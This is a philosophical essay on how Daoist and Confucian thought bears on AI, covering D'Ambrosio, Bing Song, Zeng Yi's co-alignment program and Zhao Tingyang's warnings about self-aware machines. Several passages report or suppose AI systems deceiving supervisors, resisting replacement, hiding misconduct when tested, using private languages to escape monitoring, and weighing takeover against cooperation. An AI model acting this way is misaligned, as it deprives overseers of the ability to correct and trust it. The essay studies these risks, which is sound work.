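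There is much less evidence for the machine heart itself. The Shanghai-based philosopher Paul D'Ambrosio takes the gardener to be worried about becoming mechanistic, and thinks the same is happening to people who rely on AI. In *A Daoist-Inspired Critique of AI's Promises*, D'Ambrosio (2025) supports this with an anecdote but no data. The economist Joshua Gans rewarded his daughter with a sweet whenever she helped her little brother use the toilet, so she made the boy drink more water. She treated being a sister as a matter of incentives, as her father had treated bringing up children.

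The story makes the second link of the chain believable, because the girl learned to scheme by working within a system of rewards. It also weakens the first link, since there was no machine in the house. If rewards can produce a machine heart by themselves, the remedy may be to change the rewards and keep the machine. Researchers could test this by giving some families an AI planner that counts the minutes saved, others the same planner without the counter, and a third group no planner. Some months later, they could ask everyone to do an unpaid favour for a neighbour.

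Someone who took the gardener seriously would do some things by hand even when software did them better and there was no danger of forgetting how. A developer who took him seriously would remove the counters, streaks and scores that tell users how productive they have been. His objection goes further than the case of the invented city that regularly switches off its water network, where the city's planners still weigh lost water against the risk of a disaster. The gardener would see harm even in a system that never failed and whose engineers forgot nothing, if it had led them to see everything in terms of output. An ordinary risk assessment would not list that harm. It may not be common, though, and "sure to" is far stronger than the evidence supports.

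### D'Ambrosio on prediction and fixed values

D'Ambrosio mainly criticises the promise that AI will let people predict and control the world, and the plan to make AI safe by aligning it with human values. He says AI programs find correlations in records of past behaviour and then intervene in what they are predicting. When Netflix recommends *Emma*, it is predicting that you will click on the film if Netflix shows it to you, not that you would have looked for it yourself. He cites the sociologist Sarah Brayne, who says police software can work the same way. Officers go where the program sends them and find crime there, and their reports become data for its next prediction.

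Brayne's criticism is sound, but it does not depend on Laozi. D'Ambrosio connects it with chapter 57 of the *Daodejing*, where more laws bring more robbers and the sage lets people transform themselves. Some courts require judges to look at sentencing suggestions from an algorithm, and reformers want the algorithm to be fairer and more transparent. Drawing on the chapter, D'Ambrosio would first ask why anyone wants the algorithm there, and a court that took his advice might decide not to buy it.

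D'Ambrosio's argument about values starts from chapter 2 of the *Daodejing*, which says that once everyone knows the beautiful as beautiful, there is already the ugly. Adopting any scheme of values means deciding in advance what will count. A strict deontologist, who judges acts by duty, knows before hearing a case that its consequences will not matter. Programming a value into a machine narrows it further, because someone has to write it as mathematics. D'Ambrosio's example is differential privacy. In its standard form, removing one person's data may change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>, and a smaller ε means stricter privacy. This definition does not cover other breaches of privacy, such as a husband reading his wife's diary. From such cases D'Ambrosio concludes that "AI itself is an ethic", a way of seeing everything as a problem to optimize.

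The diary shows that one definition of privacy leaves something out, but not that a system built from mathematics must see the world mathematically. The gardener's nerve cells work by chemistry, yet he does not experience his cabbages as chemistry. D'Ambrosio also says that AI divides the world into rigid categories with little room for ambiguity. That describes a credit-scoring form better than a language model, which assigns probabilities to many possible next words and can explain both readings of Confucius's remark about the gardener.

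A user who wants to poison his neighbour is a harder problem for D'Ambrosio. The *Zhuangzi* recommends lodging in a perspective for a while without clinging to it, which may be good advice for a scholar who would never harm anyone. But a developer has to decide beforehand that the program will refuse to help, and hold to that decision however persuasive the user is. This is a fixed value, and it is hard to see how a looser one would be better.

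D'Ambrosio makes one suggestion that an engineer could build. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines whose only objective is to realize human preferences. These machines start out uncertain about what the preferences are and learn about them from people's behaviour. D'Ambrosio would have the machine enhance preferences instead of maximizing their realization, and *remain* uncertain about them. The first change is vague, but an example shows what the second could achieve. Suppose a program that manages an old woman's affairs is considering selling her piano while she is in hospital. It estimates a 70% chance that she would be pleased, which it scores as 10, and a 30% chance that she would be heartbroken, which it scores as −20. Selling is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, so the program would sell if it had to decide alone. Asking her first is worth 0.7 × 10 =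 7, because she can say no. If the program becomes certain that she would be pleased, selling and asking are both worth 10, and asking no longer has any advantage.

A machine that stayed uncertain would therefore keep a reason to let people stop it. Russell values uncertainty for similar reasons, so the Daoist contribution only amends his scheme, but it addresses the stage at which the protection wears off. The drawback is that an assistant that never became sure of anything would ask about the piano every morning. The calculation also assumes that the woman knows what she wants, which the *Zhuangzi* gives us reasons to doubt.

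Robin R. Wang makes a related point with a line from the *Daodejing*, "the bright Dao appears dim". People can hold back from a conclusion when explaining something would distort it, but Wang (2026) writes in *The Bright Machine and the Dim Human* that machines "cannot choose to dim themselves". This is wrong as a description of behaviour, since developers do train models to withhold answers. If Wang means that a model's reticence is not a real choice, the argument needs an account of choice, which the line from the *Daodejing* does not supply. Either way, it is still good design to reward a program for stopping short when a confident answer would mislead.

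### Can a computer learn the wheelwright's knack?

SCMP's *How Taoist teachings can expose the hype and pretensions of artificial intelligence* quotes Wheelwright Bian's speech from the *Zhuangzi* and concludes that computers cannot capture embodied skill, "perhaps even in principle". The argument needs three premises: Bian's skill lies in his hand and heart, he cannot put it into words, and a computer can do only what somebody has put into words. According to De Reu and Hong's *What is the Wheelwright Bian Story About?*, most interpreters also understand the story to be about a skill that Bian cannot put into words.

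The third premise fairly describes older programs, which followed rules written out by programmers, but not machine learning. D'Ambrosio explains that computers became good at telling cats from dogs after programmers stopped trying to define a cat and instead supplied many labelled pictures. Bian presumably learned in a similar way, through trial and error. The chatbots of 2026 write idiomatic Chinese, although no grammarian has stated all the rules for doing so.

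Physical skill is a fairer test, and the claim about principle also fails there. In 2025 a team at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of eight pig gallbladders without human intervention. It had learned from recordings of people performing the procedure, so nobody had to put the surgeon's touch into words first. The robot performed only one stage of one operation, on organs from dead animals, while Cook Ding cut up a whole ox. But the task still required skilled cutting in soft tissue that varies from one animal to the next.

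A trained network resembles Bian in that even its programmers cannot say exactly how it does what it does. But a company can copy the network onto a thousand machines in an afternoon, while Bian could not pass his skill on to his son and so was still making wheels at seventy.

Bian's remark about dregs is a better argument against some AI than his remark about his hand. A model that has learned carpentry only from manuals is in Duke Huan's position, with access only to what dead carpenters managed to write down. Its developer should give it practice with wood, or at least recordings of people working, and its user should trust it less on how to use a chisel than on the history of chisels. The claim that computers cannot acquire skill even in principle does more practical harm, because an apprentice who believed it would think his trade was safe from automation. Lu places the permanent gap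 in abstract conceptual reasoning instead, but AI systems that prove new mathematical theorems have already closed it.

SCMP also describes skill as something that enriches the person who has it. The existence of robot surgeons doesn't disprove this. Even if a robot carved every ox perfectly, Cook Ding would still lose something by putting down his knife. The gardener likewise cared about what the work did for him, not whether a machine could do it.

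### Wuwei as a rule for machines

After discussing the gardener's warning, Lu sets out four principles for governing AI. One is *wuwei*, which Lu reasonably explains as not interfering against the nature of a thing. For AI, Lu takes this to mean a system that monitors itself, forecasts its own risks and corrects its own behaviour, so that it keeps serving human welfare and public order without real-time human supervision.

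This is an odd idea to take from a tradition that Lu has just used to warn against handing over our judgment. In chapter 57 of the *Daodejing*, the ruler refrains from acting and the people put themselves in order. Lu casts human supervisors as the ruler and the AI as the people. But the ruler can leave the people alone because they have natures of their own, which go well if nobody forces them. A model's dispositions come from the company that trained it, so supervisors who leave it alone leave in place whatever the training produced, including any mistakes. Elsewhere in the article, Lu asks for strict assessment of high-risk systems before release and continuous tracking afterwards, which is sensible but hard to reconcile with the idea that the machine will correct itself.

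*Wuwei*, which one writer uses to argue for supervising machines less, can also support using fewer of them. D'Ambrosio thinks there would be less bias and unfairness if people did not adopt AI so quickly, which is also a form of not forcing things. Cook Ding's practice suggests another rule. He slows down at difficult places, watches closely and barely moves the knife. A developer could similarly have an AI agent work quickly through routine cases and stop for a person at unusual ones, though many engineers would build in this kind of escalation anyway.

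A Big Think (2025) excerpt from the book *Machine Decision Is Not Final* presents Cook Ding's effortless carving as arguably in line with the bottom-up methods of machine learning. It then cautions that arguments for a natural affinity between AI and Chinese philosophy can easily serve business interests and geopolitical aims. In Noema's *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*, Yuk Hui also draws on Daoism, but to develop a theory of technology in general.

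Lu's other principles mostly restate familiar policy. Lu derives energy-saving algorithms from "the Dao follows nature" and bias audits from the equality of things. Both proposals are worthwhile, but neither depends on the *Zhuangzi*. "The use of the useless" could have led to a less familiar proposal. In the *Zhuangzi*, the things that flourish are those that nobody else has a use for, but Lu turns this into a list of further uses for AI in art, education and psychological support. A school that followed the *Zhuangzi* more closely might set aside one afternoon a week for children to draw badly by hand, with no person or machine marking the result.

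## Harmony and coexistence: does a less human-centered worldview lower the fear of AI?

Some writers count Daoism among the reasons people in China are calm about AI, even though the gardener by the Han River, in a Daoist story, lost his temper over a wooden lever. Bing Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center, makes this case for Daoism, Confucianism and Buddhism. Song's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* tries to explain why there has been "much less panic in China than in the West" about existential risks, meaning dangers that could end humanity or permanently wreck its future.

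Song's main reason is that none of the three traditions sets human beings above the rest of nature. Confucians and Daoists both draw on the *I Ching*, or *Book of Changes*, which describes heaven, earth and humanity as a trinity in which people belong to nature and flourish only if they follow its laws. Buddhists regard humans as one kind of sentient being among many. Song adds that the *I Ching* treats constant change as normal, so uncertainty does not need to be corrected. All three traditions also hold that a good society starts with people improving themselves, so a philosopher who hears about dangerous machines will look first at the people building them.

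Song makes three claims that need separate evidence. The first is about old texts, the second is about how people in China feel now, and the third is that the texts help explain that feeling.

### Old texts and present attitudes

The claim that the Chinese texts are less human-centered is only partly right. Song herself credits humans with a unique ability to learn from nature and help heaven and earth flourish. Xunzi went further and ranked humans as the noblest beings in the world. He reasoned that fire and water have energy but no life, plants have life but no awareness, and animals have awareness but no sense of rightness, while humans have all four. When a stable burned down, Confucius asked whether anyone was hurt and did not ask about the horses.

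Even where the texts deny humans a special place in the universe, they give no reason to think AI is safe. Song points out that AI is not a natural development, so someone who believes in the unity of humans and nature should want to guide it and sometimes suppress it, as many philosophers in China advocate. And if humans have no special place, nothing in the universe is looking after them. In chapter 5 of the *Daodejing*, heaven and earth are not humane and treat all things as straw dogs, the figures that people used in sacrifices and then threw away. Accepting this view might make someone mind human extinction less, but it gives them no reason to think extinction is less likely.

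The other two premises don't support calm either. Song illustrates the acceptance of change with a line from Richard Wilhelm, the German translator of the *I Ching*: "There is no situation without a way out." But extinction would have no way out. And if only ethically reflective people can create morally sound AI, then developers racing one another for money and prestige ought to frighten a Confucian more than an engineer who believes in good software.

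Song reports that many Chinese philosophers are deeply concerned about the loss of human autonomy and of meaning in life. Confucians seem the most alarmed, because robots that look after the old threaten the family. Chinese philosophers may still fear extinction less than some of their Western colleagues do. Song cites no survey of people other than philosophers. The Big Think excerpt mentions studies that find little fear of AI in China, but also calls attitudes inside and outside the country "ambivalent and contradictory". By 2026 some prominent Chinese figures were worried about extinction too, including Qing Yuan in *Qiushi*. The AI researcher Zeng Yi is China's best-known advocate of harmony between humans and AI. His interview in China Daily, *Superintelligence development* (2026), is subtitled "Better slow than sorry" and explains why he thinks safety should be the top priority.

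The causal claim, that a less human-centered worldview lowers the fear of AI, is the weakest of the three. Song concedes that human-centered thinking is still prevalent in "rapidly industrializing China". If so, most people there do not hold the worldview that is said to reduce their fear, and the philosophers who do hold it are worried. Song could reply that the traditions influence people through habits and stories, even if no one consciously believes in them. That is possible, but quotations from the classics are not enough to show it.

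History also gives some reason for doubt. *AI Narratives*, the Berggruen Institute's report on a 2020 workshop, describes the historian Zhang Baichun's observation that ancient Chinese philosophers were suspicious of machines, but inventors carried on under the Han, the Tang and later dynasties. Song, who took part, agreed that ancient China's philosophies did not seem to have inhibited its technologies. If the texts had so little influence on what people built then, we should hesitate to use them to explain how people feel about AI now.

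Song's essay offers a simpler explanation: many Chinese philosophers doubt that machines will ever be more intelligent than humans. That doubt would explain their calm without any appeal to the *I Ching*. It is a forecast about technology, and recent progress in AI has made it much harder to defend. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking people in one Chinese city how capable they expect AI to become, whether they practice Buddhism or Daoism, and how much they fear AI. If cosmology matters, those who practice should be less afraid than those who don't but expect equally capable machines.

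### Another super-being

Daoist teaching has many immortals, so Song suggests that AI "could be just another form of super-being". At the 2020 workshop, Gai Fei, a specialist in Chinese philosophy at Yunnan University, explained why this might be comforting. She said Western stories often portray supernatural beings as dark and uncommunicative, while Chinese stories tend to portray them as benign beings that may bless people who treat them well. The Big Think excerpt also names two contemporary philosophers, Li Chenyang and Yao Zhongqiu, who would include AI systems in the Confucian order as creatures (*wu*) with which people can have friendly relations.

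This may explain why someone would welcome a superintelligence, but it gives no reason to expect a safe one, because a program's behavior depends on how its developers trained it, not on the stories its users grew up with. The stories are also less reassuring than Gai suggests. In the sixteenth-century novel *Journey to the West*, the rulers of Heaven try to placate the Monkey King with an official post. He finds the post insulting and rampages through Heaven, and its armies cannot stop him. The Buddha traps him under a mountain for five hundred years. When he comes out to protect a travelling monk, he wears a gold band that tightens around his head whenever the monk recites a spell.

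Daoists have reason to trust immortals because many immortals began as humans and became immortal through long discipline. An AI system has no such history, so comparing AI to immortals would reassure people only if someone gave machines an equivalent of that discipline.

### Zeng Yi's symbiosis

Zeng, who works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is trying to do this. He was the lead drafter of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019). His slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, name the Confucian exemplary person, the Daoist *zhenren* ("a man of pure soul") and the Buddha among his models for future AI.

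His program began with a set of Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles in 2018. In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) compared these with 26 other sets from governments, companies and researchers. They complained that most of the others ignored superintelligence and considered only what was good for humans. They argued that designers should treat both people and future AI as "cognitive living systems". The engineers' association IEEE had recommended that AI always be subordinate to human judgment and control for the foreseeable future. Zeng and his co-authors also criticized many AI companies for not taking safety seriously, and they did not offer harmony as a substitute for safety.

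Zeng (2020), in *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, traced the idea to Confucian harmony. He illustrated what he thinks is wrong with current AI with the software that Chinese food-delivery companies used to set riders' deadlines. If some riders managed a faster time, the software held the others to that time and fined those who were late, so riders broke traffic rules and risked their lives. Zeng attributed the problem to such systems not knowing what it means to kill people, though a labour lawyer would probably first examine the responsibility of the company that collected the fines.

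*Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (Zeng, Lu and Sun, 2023) sets out duties for both humans and AI. It covers superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches humans in all cognitive functions, and describes both as alive. Under its principles, these systems must not harm humans or stand by while humans come to harm, and may protect their own existence only if this endangers nobody else. Humans must not threaten the survival of AI systems as a group for human benefit, unless humanity's existence is at stake, and must respect an AI's privacy as long as it poses no actual challenge to human safety.

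The privacy rule would be hard to apply to a system that might be deceiving people, because inspectors would have to look inside it to find out whether it was dangerous. The drafters are less worried about this than they might be because they expect a superintelligence to surpass humans in empathy and altruism, which they infer from its definition as surpassing humans in every cognitive function. But a system could be very good at working out what people feel without caring about them, just as a successful swindler can.

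### From control to co-alignment

Zeng's group acknowledged this difference two years later. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, first circulated as *Redefining Superalignment*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) warn that an AI could use its understanding of other minds to deceive people and escape oversight. The paper is about aligning AI systems much smarter than humans. One existing approach is to have a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Researchers have trained GPT-4 under the supervision of a GPT-2-level model and recovered much of GPT-4's ability. Zeng's group objects that a stronger model may learn to deceive its supervisor, and that a superintelligence might not be willing to stay under supervision.

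They propose to build both external oversight and "intrinsic" alignment. For oversight, automated tests would look inside a system to find and correct values that differ from human ones, with people making the final decisions. Intrinsic alignment would come from the system's own motives. Developers would first give it a sense of self, including awareness of its actions' effects. It would then learn to distinguish itself from others, infer what they think and feel, and finally care about their interests as it cares about its own.

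The paper illustrates the need for this with the Confucian philosopher Wang Yangming (1472–1529), who taught that the mind itself has neither good nor evil, that both appear when intentions arise, and that people innately know one from the other. By the paper's analogy, an untrained model is neither good nor evil, and training on human data gives it both. Developers then use human feedback to teach it the difference, but Zeng's group thinks it cannot really know the difference without understanding, and that understanding requires a self.

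Giving machines a caring disposition does not depend on Wang Yangming's philosophy, though. Zeng's group follows the philosopher Patricia Churchland in tracing the evolution of morality to mammals' care for their young. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, arrived at a similar goal without relying on Chinese cosmology. He told the journalist Hejuan Zhao (2025) that the safest course is to design superintelligent systems that care about humans as a mother cares about her baby.

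Co-alignment is distinctive because it requires humans to change as well. Zeng's group sees no reason why a superintelligence would keep to conventional human values, and wants people and AI to work out the values of their common society together. This makes it unclear who decides when they disagree. If a superintelligence concluded that people should stop eating meat and most people refused, external oversight would make the refusal final. But Zeng's group also wants a superintelligence to discard "human biases and selfishness", and the refusal might count as an example. The group gives no procedure for determining whether a human decision reflects such a bias.

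Suppose that after ten years of talking to the system every evening, most people have given up meat. Humans and AI now agree, so co-alignment would appear to have worked whether the system persuaded people with good reasons or wore them down. An engineer who tries to keep AI to a fixed set of human values can at least notice when those values have changed. A supporter of co-alignment would need some other check, such as asking people who have had little contact with the system to judge its arguments.

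### Sima Guang in a grid

Zeng's group has tested part of the intrinsic half of the program in a simple setting. In a story that Chinese children learn, the young Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) turns the story into a small grid world with walls, a goal, vats and sometimes a trapped person. A software agent can move, stay put or smash the vats next to it. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 for every step, with no reward for rescuing the person or penalty for breaking a vat.

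An ordinary agent, trained on these points alone, takes the shortest route. The researchers' agent also uses its own experience, including getting stuck in vats, to learn how good or bad different situations are. With this knowledge, it estimates how the trapped person is faring and how much damage an action would do. The researchers add a reward for the person's welfare and a penalty for damage.

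In a layout where rescue required a detour, the ordinary agent never saved anyone, while the full agent saved people 99.8% of the time. Where nobody was trapped but a vat stood in the way, the ordinary agent left 3.8% of the vats intact and the full agent left 99.2%. The damage penalty alone was not enough, because an agent with only that penalty left the vats intact even when people were trapped inside. The hardest layout was meant to show the agent avoiding unnecessary damage during a rescue, but the penalty did not help there. About 52% of the vats stayed intact with it and 56% without it.

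Tong and colleagues call the agent's altruism autonomous, which is true in the limited sense that nobody assigned points to a rescue and the agent worked out for itself when one was needed. But the researchers decided that another's welfare should count and wrote this into the reward, so the agent's values came from people, as in one-way alignment. The agent had no opportunity to deceive anyone, and no human changed their values in response to it. The experiment is therefore evidence that a designed form of empathy can guide behavior in a small world, but does not test co-alignment.

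### Wang and Ma's society of many intelligences

Zeng's group hopes to make AI care about people. Wang and Ma (2023), in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, also appeal to what each side can gain. The two Xiamen University philosophers argue that AGI is impossible because no clear line could separate it from human intelligence, but that superintelligence will arrive. Their argument against AGI is unconvincing. They themselves note that we can recognize a bald man without knowing exactly how many hairs make the difference, and a machine could likewise match human abilities without a sharp boundary.

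Wang and Ma mainly argue that only two kinds of society are possible afterwards. In a single-intelligence society, every new kind of intelligent being destroys and replaces the old one. This is a zero-sum game, and humans would have no advantage over a superintelligence. In a multi-intelligence society, several kinds live together and all can gain. Wang and Ma list nine kinds of intelligent being, including enhanced humans, robots, virtual beings and swarms. They warn that superintelligence could enslave or exterminate humanity, and call for legislation, independent ethics reviews and efforts to instill compassion in machines. But they also want people to give up the position that AI must only obey humans, and think precaution should gradually shift from blocking AI to channelling it.

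Wang and Ma say they rely on evolutionary theory and game theory, but they do not work out a game. A simple one shows that the stronger side can lack a reason to cooperate even when both sides would gain from it. Suppose that if humans and a superintelligence cooperate, the machine gains 6 and humans gain 4. If the machine takes over, it gains 8 and humans get nothing. Cooperation produces more in total, 10 against 8, but the machine does better by taking over. It would cooperate only if humans could reduce its gain from a takeover by more than 2 or increase its gain from cooperation by more than 2.

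### Does coexistence need a machine that already cooperates?

Zeng's proposal has the same difficulty, because mutual adaptation seems to require the disposition it is supposed to produce. To work out common values with people, a machine has to be honest about its own values and willing to change them. A machine like that is already aligned in the most important respect, and one that lacks these traits could fake them.

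Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no guarantee" that a superintelligence will live in harmony with humans. Their closest reply to the circularity is that developers should give AI its sense of self and empathy now, while people can still control it, much as parents bring up a child. Humans and AI would design values together only later, once the AI is capable of it. *Journey to the West* follows the same sequence, since the Monkey King's band disappears after he has become a Buddha. This sequence removes the circularity, but it makes the first stage ordinary one-way alignment, with all its unsolved problems, and someone also has to know when the AI's constraints can be removed.

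Another reply is that coexistence does not require goodwill. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of bees, which humans could exterminate but protect because they pollinate crops. Horses are a less comforting example, since farmers looked after them for centuries but kept far fewer once they had tractors.

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model when self-interest is enough for AI systems to help humans. In their model, families of AI systems copy themselves and compete for resources. Helping humans slows a family's growth, while its rivals share the benefits of a thriving human population, so helping seems a losing strategy. But systems that share software can all fail at once and may then need people to restore them. If people restore the helpful ones first, helping works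 as insurance against such a failure.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a selfish family doubles in each of nine good years, but only 1% of it survives a crash in the tenth. It ends up at 2⁹ × 0.01, or about 5 times its original size. A helpful family grows by only 80% a year, but people restore 30% of it after the crash, so it ends up at 1.8⁹ × 0.3, or about 60 times its original size. If the selfish family could repair itself equally well, it would reach 2⁹ × 0.3, or about 154 times its original size, and helping would no longer be an advantage.

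Lo and Zhao prove a general version of this result for their model. If people are too poor at telling helpful systems from selfish ones, or if AI becomes too good at restoring itself, natural selection favors no helpful behavior. Even when some survives, it may be too little to keep humans from dying out. Strict control does not solve the problem either, because severe penalties combined with imperfect checks can favor systems that only appear to comply. These results depend on assumptions about how AI reproduces, and AI companies may continue to choose which models to copy for other reasons. But the model supplies the conditions that Wang and Ma leave out, and progress in AI tends to weaken them.

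The model also gives some support to Zeng's view that humans have duties in the relationship. In the model, the people who check which systems are helpful bear the cost of checking, while everyone benefits. People who leave the work to others therefore do better, and the checking can die out. The duty that follows is to keep inspecting the machines, which is more mundane than respecting an AI's dignity or privacy. A government could fund the inspections with taxes so that the people who check do not bear the whole cost.

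## Zhao Tingyang on self-aware machines and human survival

Zeng's group wants to give AI a sense of self so that it can learn to care about people. Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in Beijing, thinks a machine with a sense of self is the kind that could end human existence. He argued this in a long essay in 2018 and a paper in 2019, and returned to it in his short 2022 book, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence*. The myth is the arrival of a superintelligence that unsettles humanity's place as the being that thinks and decides, and the elegy is for humanity.

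Ding introduced the 2018 essay to English-speaking readers in *ChinAI Newsletter #14*, asking in the headline whether Zhao was the Bostrom of China. The reference is to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the subject widely known. Zhao separates near worries from distant ones. The near ones are unemployment, AI weapons, people's alienation from one another and a paradox about self-driving cars. Zhao distinguishes this paradox from the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five.

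None of these near-term worries requires a self-aware machine, since a weapon can kill the wrong people without self-awareness. So when Zhao says the danger of AI lies in self-consciousness, he must mean the long-term danger that a superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence.

### Rules, reflection and language

Zhao (2019), in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, holds that a machine that only works within rules somebody else chose is not a threat to humanity, however great its capacity. A chess program, for example, can beat every human player, but it only looks for the best move under the existing rules and will never suggest changing them. A machine becomes a threat if it can reflect on its own system, because it would then know how to remake that system with new rules.

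In *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, a review of the book, Zhou explains Zhao's distinction between present AI and a "super Turing machine." Zhao regards present AI as a Turing machine, the idealized computer Alan Turing described in 1936, which reads and writes symbols according to a finite table of rules. He thinks such a machine cannot deal properly with infinity or with questions about itself, and that it lacks subjectivity, a point of view of its own. A super Turing machine would have subjectivity and free will, and could change its own programs and society's norms to suit its needs.

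In Zhao's argument, language gives the machine the means to do this. Chess notation can record a game but cannot express the thought that chess is a waste of time. Chinese and English can express that thought, and can also describe chess notation, computer code and themselves. If AI invented a language with the same range, he argues, it could use it to reinterpret and rebuild every program it runs on. *人工智能的心智及其限度* ("The mind of artificial intelligence and its limits"), a paper that takes up Zhao's discussion, connects language with the ability to say no. A mind that can doubt its own thoughts can change how it carries out a task or refuse it.

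The claim about Turing machines is the weakest step, because programs can refer to themselves. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can, in effect, obtain its own code and compute with it, and programmers have long written software that rewrites itself. A machine also doesn't need to invent a language, because today's chatbots already use human language and can discuss the rules their developers gave them. The more practical danger of a private language is that developers could not read it, and they monitor AI agents partly by reading the reasoning that the agents write in ordinary words.

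These corrections affect how soon one should expect trouble. In Zhao's account, a barrier that nobody knows how to cross separates present machines from dangerous ones. If Turing machines can already represent and alter their own rules, there may be no such barrier, only gradual improvement in how well systems do this.

### What makes an event "ontological"

Zhao calls AI an ontological event. Ontology is the branch of philosophy that deals with what exists. Yang and colleagues (2026) give two versions of Zhao's definition in *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence"). In 2022, he defined an ontological event as one that starts a new problem and gives human life and thought a new origin. In 2023, he redefined it as one big enough to change the structure of civilization and the way people exist. Such an event may be the invention of a technology,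 a body of knowledge, an institution, a faith or a set of values.

Farming and writing would presumably count under either definition, while the electric toothbrush would not. Under the 2022 definition, we can already call AI an ontological event because it has raised a new kind of question. Under the later one, we have to judge how large AI's effects are, and Zhao offers no scale for doing so.

Yang (2025), in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* ("Reflections on the continuity theory of AI"), reports a related idea of Zhao's, the "upgrade of existence", in which an invention opens up new ways of living and so defines a new possible world. Superintelligence differs from inventions such as farming because its upgrade might exclude humans, which Zhao calls "de-existence" in the book.

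If a superintelligence kept everyone alive, healthy and amused but made all the laws itself, that would be an ontological event, even though nobody had died. A risk assessor who counted only deaths would miss it. Bostrom would include it, because he also counts the permanent loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe. The safety debate had therefore already recognized the harm that the concept of an ontological event describes. The concept also doesn't help estimate how likely such an event is, and the example of farming shows that an ontological event may be welcome.

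### Can a machine be dangerous without knowing that it exists?

Self-awareness isn't part of the usual argument for AI risk. As Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne state it in *AI Safety*, an AI with superhuman capacities could use them to pursue any kind of goal, and some goals might require destroying humanity. The destruction could be deliberate or accidental, and could come from a misaligned system or a person misusing an obedient one.

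A government might tell a system that is not self-aware to keep electricity prices as low as possible. The system might find that prices fall when demand falls, and that disconnecting hospitals reduces demand fastest. If it ran a small grid, an engineer would notice and reconnect them. If its capabilities grew until it controlled a continent's power and could predict engineers' actions better than any human, the same system could kill a great many people without changing in any other way.

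Zeng also puts more weight on capability than Zhao does in explaining the danger. In his *People's Daily* interview, he says that even a slight mismatch between a superintelligence's goals and human values could become catastrophic once its abilities magnify it. He agrees with Zhao that a superintelligence would develop its own consciousness. But he also cites research in which current language models used deception when they faced replacement, and hid misconduct when they detected that they were being tested. These models were already doing some of what Zhao fears, though few people think they are self-conscious in the full sense.

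Zhao could reply that a model that recognizes a test is showing the beginnings of self-consciousness. He describes the dangerous trait as a capacity to reflect on one's own system, which a program might have without feeling anything. This reading makes his claim much stronger, because a system that can represent its own situation, including who can switch it off, is harder to control than an equally clever one that cannot. But reflection in this sense is itself a capability, which comes in degrees and which developers can measure, so Zhao can no longer contrast self-consciousness with capability. If he instead means an inner life, the contrast remains, but the electricity system shows that a machine can be deadly without one.

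A regulator would have to choose between these readings. There is no reliable test for an inner life, so a regulator who tried to detect one might approve a powerful system because it seemed to lack an inner life. Testing whether a system could recognize an inspection or alter its own instructions would be useful, but the regulator would still need separate limits on what the system could do.

### The case against teaching machines our values

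For Zhao, the most dangerous AI would be one that could learn what people want, feel and care about, because he thinks all hostility grows out of such wants and values. This puts him at odds with most people who work on AI safety, who often combine efforts to make AI safe with efforts to align its values or goals with ours, as Cappelen and colleagues note.

Zhao argues that hostility requires wanting or valuing something, so a machine that wants nothing has no reason to be hostile to us, however clever it is. He thinks that if we teach it to want what people want and care as they do, we give it the reasons people fight, and that if it could also rewrite its rules, nothing would stop it from acting on those reasons.

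The argument holds even if the machine does not pick up our vices. People fight for justice, God and their children as well as for money. A machine that had learned to love justice could decide that it had a grievance, because it works without pay for owners who may delete it. Making its values better would not obviously help, since a keener sense of justice might make the grievance worse.

Zeng's interview provides some support for Zhao's view. He points out that the internet holds vast records of people behaving badly and says that a superintelligence will inevitably learn from them. The models that deceived people to avoid replacement may have been imitating what frightened people do. Another explanation is that almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running, because it cannot achieve the goal after being replaced. If Zhao is right, a model trained without stories of ambition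 and revenge would not resist replacement, whereas under the other explanation it would still resist if it had a goal to finish.

The electricity system is a counterexample to the idea that a machine without human values is safe. It cuts off the patients because it gives their lives no weight, not because it is hostile to them, much as humans destroy anthills without any hostility to ants. Zhao's argument addresses only the danger that an AI with human values might have reasons to attack us. It doesn't address the danger that an AI without any would have no reason to spare us.

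"Learning" human values can also mean either knowing what people want or coming to want it oneself. A nurse can learn that her patient longs for whisky without longing for it herself. Today's chatbots have already learned an enormous amount about human desires from text, so if knowledge alone were the problem, it would be too late to avoid it. Zhao's warning makes more sense if it is about machines that come to have such desires. It would then barely apply to some kinds of alignment. Stuart Russell's preference-learning machines, for example, would be like the nurse, learning what people want without coming to want it themselves.

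The warning applies much more directly to Zeng's plan to give AI a self and then empathy, and to Hinton's hope for machines that care about us as a mother does. A mother may do terrible things to anyone who threatens her baby, and a superintelligence that loved humanity might do the same to any humans it considered a threat to the rest.

Zhao's premises would instead favour machines without wants. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed something close to this, a "scientist AI" that explains and predicts without pursuing aims in the world. Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, reports that many consider the proposal too idealistic. Companies earn money from agents that carry out tasks such as booking a flight, rather than from systems that can only explain which flight would be best.

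### Energy without limit

In his 2018 essay, Zhao sets three conditions for a safe superintelligence rather than relying on keeping human values out of machines. The first is energy so plentiful, perhaps from extremely efficient solar power, that humans and machines need not compete for it.

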